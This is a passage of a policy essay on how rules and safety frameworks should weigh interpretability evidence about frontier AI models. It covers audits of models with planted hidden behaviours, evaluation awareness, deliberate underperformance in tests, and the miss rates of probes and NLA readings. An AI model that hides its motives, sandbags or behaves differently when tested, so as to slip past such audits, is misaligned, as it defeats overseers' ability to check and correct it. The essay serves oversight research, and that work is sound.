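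Averages can hide cases where a tool is essential, so individual behaviours are worth checking. One set of models was sceptical about AI regulation. On the easiest version, the auditor noticed this in 1 of 16 investigations by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. With either of two black-box tools, it noticed the scepticism in 15 of 16. Another set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The auditor did not find this with any white-box tool, but found it in 15 of 16 investigations when the model wrote the user's messages.

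The comparison didn't quite give the auditors equal compute. Each investigation was limited to 25,000 tokens of the auditor's own writing, so neither the second language model's prompts nor the training of an SAE counted toward the limit. Training NLAs can take considerable compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training for one open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours. A fair test would give the black-box auditor all 576 processor-hours if the NLA were used for a single audit, or about 6 per audit if it were used for 100.

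The benchmark also provides little evidence about models that act differently when they recognise a test, where white-box evidence is most attractive. Its models deny their behaviour when asked, but they don't change it when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's game came closer, because some of its models deliberately underperformed in evaluations. Probes were a better guide there than black-box methods, but not reliable enough for the auditors to win. White-box tools may therefore be worth using mainly on models that hide what they do, and a benchmark for frontier oversight should include more such models.

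### Forecasts on file before the experiment

People can nearly always find an explanation that fits a result they have already seen. Psychologists responded to a run of unreliable findings by registering their analyses in advance, so that readers could tell predictions from explanations devised afterward. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability researchers should do the same.

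In 2017, SHAP's users could have written down the prediction that raising a variable with a positive SHAP value would raise the model's output, and then tested it. They could have learned then that a positive value does not reliably predict this, which Bilodeau's team showed five years later.

Anthropic's three comparisons of evaluation awareness come close to such a test, since the NLA readings moved broadly as expected. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't describe registering a forecast beforehand, and they predicted only the direction of change.

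A stricter version of the test would require the tool's output to predict behaviour. Suppose a developer uses an NLA review to sort 400 new test scenarios into 200 where suspicion of being tested appears to have shaped the model's choice and 200 where it doesn't. Before removing the signs of a test, the developer files a forecast that doing so will change the model's behaviour in at least 30 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second. If behaviour changes in about 15 per cent of both groups, the review has failed, however convincing its descriptions are.

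Forecasts for single cases allow a finer comparison. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If a model's conduct changes in 10 per cent of scenarios, someone who forecasts 0.1 every time gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A white-box review has to score lower than that to be useful, and lower than a competent reader of the transcripts to justify its cost. A good score would still be evidence only about the kind of scenario tested. A developer could also file many forecasts and publicise only those that came true, so an outsider should hold the full list.

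### Repetition by people outside the developer

An outside team should be able to run the method on its own choice of cases and reach the same conclusion. This already happens for small open models, including with NLAs and Apollo Research's deception probe. Sheshadri's team has also released its models, training data and AI auditor.

Results on frontier models are harder to repeat, and sometimes outsiders can't even reproduce the behaviour that needs explaining. For example, researchers weakened Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to give the even numbers that its prompt rewarded by editing an NLA's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose that the original behaviour was sensitive to small details and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the model, which would leave outsiders unable to repeat the test. The finding may still be right, but for now it rests on one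 company's experiment.

Two teams that use the same flawed method will get the same wrong answer. Outsiders should therefore choose some of the prompts, tokens and controls, and retrain the tool from a different random start when feasible.

### "The model did not believe it was being tested"

Courts have long faced a related problem with forensic evidence. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) examined methods such as matching fingerprints and bite marks, and distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. It has validity as applied if it is also "reliably applied in practice", as Hot Air's summary of the report, *We can't trust forensic science* (2016), puts it. A laboratory could fail by misapplying a sound method or by carefully following one that doesn't work.

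PCAST held that when a method depends on human judgment, the only way to establish its validity is to count how often examiners get the right answer. It called this a "black-box test" because the test treats the examiner as the black box. A white-box tool needs the same kind of test, since someone has to interpret its output.

The Justice Department declined to adopt the advisers' recommendations, and the FBI called their criteria subjective, according to Kaminar's article for Texas prosecutors. One criticism in the article is that an error rate measured on certain analysts applies only to those analysts, not to the whole discipline. This criticism is fair, and it applies to AI auditors too. If a developer replaces the Claude model that reads the NLA's descriptions, the old error rate may no longer hold.

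Suppose a system card states, based on NLA readings, that a model did not believe it was being tested. For foundational validity, the method must have a low miss rate on models that do hold this belief. Anthropic's three comparisons show that the readings respond to things that ought to affect the belief, but they don't measure the miss rate. The blackmail test shows only that the method misses some cases.

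Researchers could get a better answer by planting the belief themselves. They could train a model on invented documents stating that requests about a certain town always come from evaluators, and train it never to mention this. Auditors who didn't know about the town would then try to identify which requests the model associated with testing. The experiment should include a town with no such association as a negative control.

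It should also include the obvious black-box alternative, asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. The question may prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model may lie. Both reasons are plausible, and a comparison on the planted belief would show how much they matter.

Validity as applied concerns the particular readings behind the system card. A reviewer would need to know whether they came from the released model, which layer the NLA read, and how the developer chose the tokens. The number of tokens alone can undermine the claim. If a share *f* of a reply's tokens carry a readable sign of suspicion, the chance that 50 random tokens miss all of them is

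$$(1 - f)^{50}$$

If a suspicion shows on 1 per cent of tokens, the chance of missing it is about 61 per cent. Reading 200 tokens reduces that chance to 13 per cent but raises the risk of a false alarm.

The statement has neither kind of validity on present evidence. A developer could defend the narrower claim that, under a specified procedure, signs of suspicion appeared in a specified share of transcripts and less often than in a comparison set. This claim would not settle what the model believed.

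## How rules and safety frameworks should refer to interpretability

The wording of a rule can determine whether a developer makes a narrow, testable claim about its white-box results or simply files them. Suppose a regulator, or a developer drafting its own safety framework, chose this wording:

> The developer shall provide interpretability analysis of the model.

A developer could comply by filing a list of SAE features, an attribution graph or a page of NLA descriptions, whatever they showed. A stronger clause would read:

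> A developer that cites an analysis of a model's internals as evidence of safety shall state the claim the analysis supports, and the model version and conditions it covers. It shall report how often the method misses the problem and how often it raises a false alarm, or state that nobody has measured these rates. Before the analysis, it shall record which results would change its decision, and how. It shall support the claim with a second method that does not rely on the same readings, and publish all results, including failures and analyses that found nothing. It shall give an independent evaluator enough access to repeat the analysis on cases the evaluator chooses. The developer shall not use a good result to replace another safeguard until the method has passed independent tests. Approval of a method lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the model or the method changes substantially.

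Each part answers a weakness in how firms and supervisors came to rely on SHAP.

| Weakness in SHAP's case | Part of the clause that answers it |
|---|---|
| A bank could file a chart under "explainability" without saying what it proved | A stated claim |
| Guidance named the tool, and firms built files and skills around it | No named method, and approval that lapses |
| A chart could satisfy the duty whether or not anyone had tested it | Error rates, or an admission that there are none |
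| Firms relied on SHAP for years before systematic tests of what it could support | No replacing of safeguards before independent tests |
| Practitioners often settled disagreements between methods arbitrarily | A decision rule recorded beforehand, and an independent second method |
| A 2019 experiment that found no benefit was easy to set aside | Publication of null results |
| A loan applicant had nothing to compare her letter with | Access for an outside evaluator |

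### One result under both clauses

Suppose an NLA review of a new model finds no sign of a hidden motive. In tests on models with planted motives, the method finds the motive 15 per cent of the time, roughly the best rate in Anthropic's experiments without access to training data. Suppose also that it reports a hidden motive in 5 per cent of harmless models.

The weak clause lets the developer write that its interpretability analysis found no evidence of hidden motives, which is true and would reassure most readers. The strong clause requires the developer to report the 15 per cent figure alongside that statement. A reader who had put the chance of a hidden motive at 10 per cent can then work out that it is now about 9 per cent, and the developer can't use the result to drop a human review.

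If the review does find signs of a motive, the same reader's estimate rises to 25 per cent. Under the weak clause, the developer can then decide that the finding isn't a significant concern, but under the strong clause it must do whatever it wrote down beforehand, such as searching the training data before release.

### Claims and outcomes instead of tools

Safety cases already let developers choose how to show that a system is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must argue for an outcome, so showing that a developer used state-of-the-art techniques is not enough. In their example, the risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows that it meets this threshold.

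The claim needs careful wording because one sentence can contain several claims. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose model accurately predicts which employees will leave within a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. Evidence that the model predicts departures doesn't establish that low scorers lack diligence or that rejecting them is beneficial.

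A system card can conflate different claims in the same way, by moving from rare signs of suspicion in NLA readings to what the model believed, and then to how it will behave in ordinary use.

Mukundan and her co-authors propose a "Validity Case" that ties each claim to its evidence and to what people may do with it. An assessor can reach four findings:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
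- If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must get more, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use is allowed.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend its use and reconsider past decisions.

The last finding, unlike a warning about a tool's limits, means revisiting past decisions. A bank that discovered its SHAP values had named the wrong factors would have to go back to the applicants who received those letters. A frontier developer would have to revisit any release that relied on an interpretability result that was later discredited.

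### How much a good result may count

Financial supervisors face a related problem when a model performs well but nobody can fully explain it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing such models if they are clearly and significantly better than simpler ones and fall only slightly short of the explainability standard. The firm would need other safeguards, such as frequent repeat testing, human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions.

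They suggest a stricter output floor for models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose the standard method requires £100 million, the bank's own model says £60 million, and the floor is 80 per cent of the standard figure. The bank must then hold £80 million. Because the model can lower the requirement by at most £20 million, a mistake in it does limited damage.

A regulator could limit white-box evidence in the same way. If other evidence put the chance of a hidden motive at 10 per cent, a good white-box result could lower that estimate only to 8 per cent under an 80 per cent floor. An untested method would have a floor of 100 per cent, so a good result from it would not lower the estimate.

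Once a method's error rates have been measured, regulators can use them to decide how much weight to give its results, as long as they allow for small samples. A method that found 18 of 20 planted flaws has an observed detection rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72 per cent. Suppose the initial estimate of the chance that a model has such a flaw is 10 per cent. If the method never raised false alarms, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 1 per cent at a 90 per cent detection rate, or about 3 per cent at a 72 per cent rate. The lower detection rate is the safer basis for a decision.

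The most detailed proposal for such thresholds comes from Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. The two researchers, from the company Lexsi Labs, propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a claim that a verifier can test, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies three kinds of evidence:

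- a probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
- an experiment showing which internal components the refusals depend on
- a comparison showing that the relevant mechanism emerged during safety training

An independent body sets minimum scores before the evaluation, because a developer that helps choose the pass mark has an interest in keeping it low. The developer and verifier may agree to raise these minimums but not lower them.

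One of the proposed minimum scores, an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe, is too weak, however. The *AgentDecept* probe passed that mark and still missed most deceptive runs at a strict threshold. A rule should instead require a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. The pilot also excludes any claim that a verifier can't decide on test cases. That leaves out the hardest claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives, which Seth and Sankarapu argue behavioural tests can't show. Orgad and colleagues observe that the problem of verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent is largely unsolved even for models with public weights.

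The 12-month period in the sample clause is a rough choice. It gives critics time to publish, which took about five months for NLAs, and gives the regulator time to read their work. But a new model can make an old error rate obsolete within weeks, so Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to specify which changes require a new assessment and who has the power to suspend use.

### A second method that can fail independently

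Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods, because one may not be fully informative for a complex model. Using several helps only if they make different mistakes. If two methods each miss 40 per cent of problems, 16 per cent of problems will get past both when their misses are independent, but 40 per cent will when they miss the same problems. In the second case, adding another method increases confidence without catching more problems.

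*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes independence among its criteria for good evidence, along with coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness. Seth and Sankarapu also rely on independence when they cite agreement among their three tests to answer the objection that white-box evidence could itself give false assurance. But all three tests examine the same model's internals, and the verifier follows the developer's published code, so a mistake in that code could affect more than one test.

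This is why the sample clause requires a method that doesn't rely on the same readings. For a claim about evaluation awareness, editing the prompt would qualify, because a describer that falsely reports suspicion doesn't affect the result of that experiment.

### Publishing choices and failures

Developers have good legal reasons not to record problems with their systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later help the other side in court. A voluntary system can therefore reward developers for not looking for problems. The sample clause carries the same risk, because a warning counts immediately but a good result counts only after tests.

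Presuming that the system is unsafe reduces this risk, because a developer that didn't look would still have to support its claim that the system is safe. It also matters that developers publish all their results, since they could otherwise report only the favourable ones.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that most talk of verifying developers' claims is premature because the claims are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants developers and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then replicate what works, scientists with different incentives could join the debate, and readers could judge the evaluators as well as the developers.

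Her point is a problem for the sample clause. The clause applies only when a developer cites an analysis as evidence of safety, so a developer could satisfy it by citing very little. It would work better alongside a general duty to publish evidence on a list of open questions, such as how evaluation awareness changes behaviour.

Some choices in an analysis are easy to miss even when the developer publishes them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) uses OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities as its main example. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as able to do the task. Choosing to overestimate danger rather than miss it is defensible, but the system card does not distinguish this choice from a purely technical decision.

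Martino Lena proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the steps at which such judgments occur. Developers would record each decision on the list with the principles behind it, and the AI Office could compare them. For an NLA review, the list might include how the developer selected transcripts, how many tokens it read, and what score it counted as evaluation awareness. A similar list for SHAP would have included the value function. Critics could then dispute specific choices, though the list wouldn't determine whether any choice was acceptable.

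### Access to repeat a reading

Researchers disagree about how much access outside evaluators need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, partly because auditors don't have to redesign a black-box test when a developer changes the model's architecture. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that seeing only outputs is too limiting, and that secure arrangements can give auditors more access without leaking sensitive information.

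The sample clause makes an evaluator's access depend on the evidence the developer cites, so a developer that cites activations has to let the evaluator examine them, while one that relies only on behaviour does not. This is fair, but it gives a secretive developer another reason to avoid white-box work. A regulator that considered such work essential for a particular risk would have to require access separately.

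In Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, the verifier uses secure hardware to repeat each test inside a sealed computing environment that the model's weights never leave. They think this is possible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests can't yet be run this way on models above about 400 billion. Frontier developers would therefore need another arrangement for now, such as evaluators working on the company's premises.

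An evaluator also needs to know which model produced a reading. The activations in the Mythos 5.1 system card came from an early snapshot, and outsiders cannot directly check how closely it matched the released model. *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes that developers publish a digital fingerprint of every deployed version, record safety tests in secure hardware, and deposit an identical copy of the model for later release, perhaps once public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. Outsiders could then check old results, but too late to influence the original decision.

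### What the existing proposals leave open

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure by companies and checks by government bodies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves open how detailed companies' frameworks should be. A clause like the one above could be part of the answer.

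| Proposal | What a firm or developer would produce | Who would judge it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Several explanation methods, plus safeguards where they fall short | Financial supervisors | How to tell whether the methods work |
| Buhl and colleagues | An argument that a system is safe enough | A reviewer, then a decision-maker | How strong the evidence must be |
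| Cotra | Much more published evidence | Outside scientists and other developers | What follows if the evidence is bad |
| Singer and colleagues, on SB 53 | A safety framework and the evidence behind it | Government bodies | How detailed the framework must be |
| Martino Lena | Decisions placed on a public list, with the principles behind them | The AI Office | Which choices are unacceptable |

These proposals mostly complement one another. A safety case can draw on published evidence, and a public list of choices makes the case easier to criticise. Given SHAP's history, the most important gap is that none of the proposals specifies what a white-box tool must achieve before its good results count as evidence.

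### The cost of leaving the method open

A rule that named SHAP would be easy to enforce, since an inspector could check whether the developer had reported SHAP values. But judging whether a developer has supported a claim takes expertise and time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training supervisors to understand firms' explanations is "no trivial task", and frontier models are harder to understand than credit models.

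Vague terms add to the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that, four years after passing a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The sample clause has the same weakness, because lawyers could dispute words like "independent", "enough" and "substantially". In its comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the institute also observes that the required government test before release would have a deadline, after which developers could release the model anyway. The testing agency's capacity would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be.

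A regulator can standardise the test without specifying the interpretability tool. An evaluator could keep a secret collection of models with planted flaws and use it to score any method, including SAEs, NLAs and ordinary conversation. Spot checks can also be small. If a fifth of a developer's readings would fail when repeated, an evaluator who repeated ten at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The evaluator would still need money and staff, so enforcement would cost more than checking that a developer had submitted a chart.

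The strong clause, with its six items, could also become a checkbox exercise. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe how safety cases can degenerate into "paper safety", where the document is merely a rubber stamp for a decision. They attribute part of the danger to developers writing the argument only when a system is ready for release. They want the case to begin early in development and continue until the system is retired, so that it can change how the system is built. Recording beforehand which result would change a decision serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. If an assessor never found a claim unsupported, that would be a sign that the procedure had failed.

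### The cost of strict tests

A rule requiring NLAs to pass demanding tests first might have kept them out of the audit that uncovered Claude Opus 4.6's faulty training data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly warn that overly strict explainability requirements could hold back useful innovation.

The sample clause avoids most of this drawback because it restricts only the use of interpretability as evidence that a model is safe. Developers can still use any tool, however new, to look for problems, and can act on what they find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) supports this distinction, since it concludes that interpretability findings can suggest tests of a safeguard but can't certify that a model is safe overall.

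False alarms are the main drawback, since they accumulate as a developer runs more analyses. If any alarm could block a release, developers would soon stop running new tools. An alarm from an untested method should therefore lead to further checks, and only a confirmed problem should stop a release.

### Should regulators wait for better evidence?

Casper and colleagues warn that demands for strong evidence can delay regulation until harm has occurred. They cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way of postponing action. Evidence can also look good until shortly before a disaster, as it did for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986. On this view, insisting on validated interpretability tools could give developers an excuse to say that nobody has proved their models dangerous.

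Some rules govern what developers may do, and others govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is the first kind and requiring a nutrition label is the second. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. Most of the sample clause works like a labeling requirement, so regulators could adopt it now.

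Requiring developers to report error rates commits a government to very little, so even people who want strong evidence before regulating can accept it. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted by Casper and colleagues, hold that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This view has some force, because a government that banned a class of models on the basis of one NLA reading would be making a serious mistake.

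Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the downsides of disclosure rules, which they describe mainly as extra paperwork. The duty to explain credit decisions is a rule about process, and it helped create demand for explanations that could look complete without being right. Casper and colleagues do want the public and the courts to examine companies' documents so that the paperwork isn't perfunctory. For example, they suggest that courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. That might encourage higher standards, but it could also make the most common method the expected one, much as supervisors came to cite SHAP's popularity.

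Publication alone also leaves readers dependent on what the developer reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the warning in California's expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification. Support for outside checks is growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls for them from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates.

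The clause should apply different standards to reassurance and to warnings, so that a lack of validated tools can't become an excuse for inaction. A developer would need measured error rates before it could use a white-box result to relax a safeguard. A regulator could order further tests based on a much less reliable warning, because an unnecessary test usually does far less harm than a missed catastrophe.

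The clause also needs a review date. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if pilots over the next two to three years showed that evidence from a model's internals was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. A regulator could write that condition into the rule. If white-box methods failed the comparison, their reassuring results would no longer count as evidence, but developers would still have to publish any warnings the methods produced.
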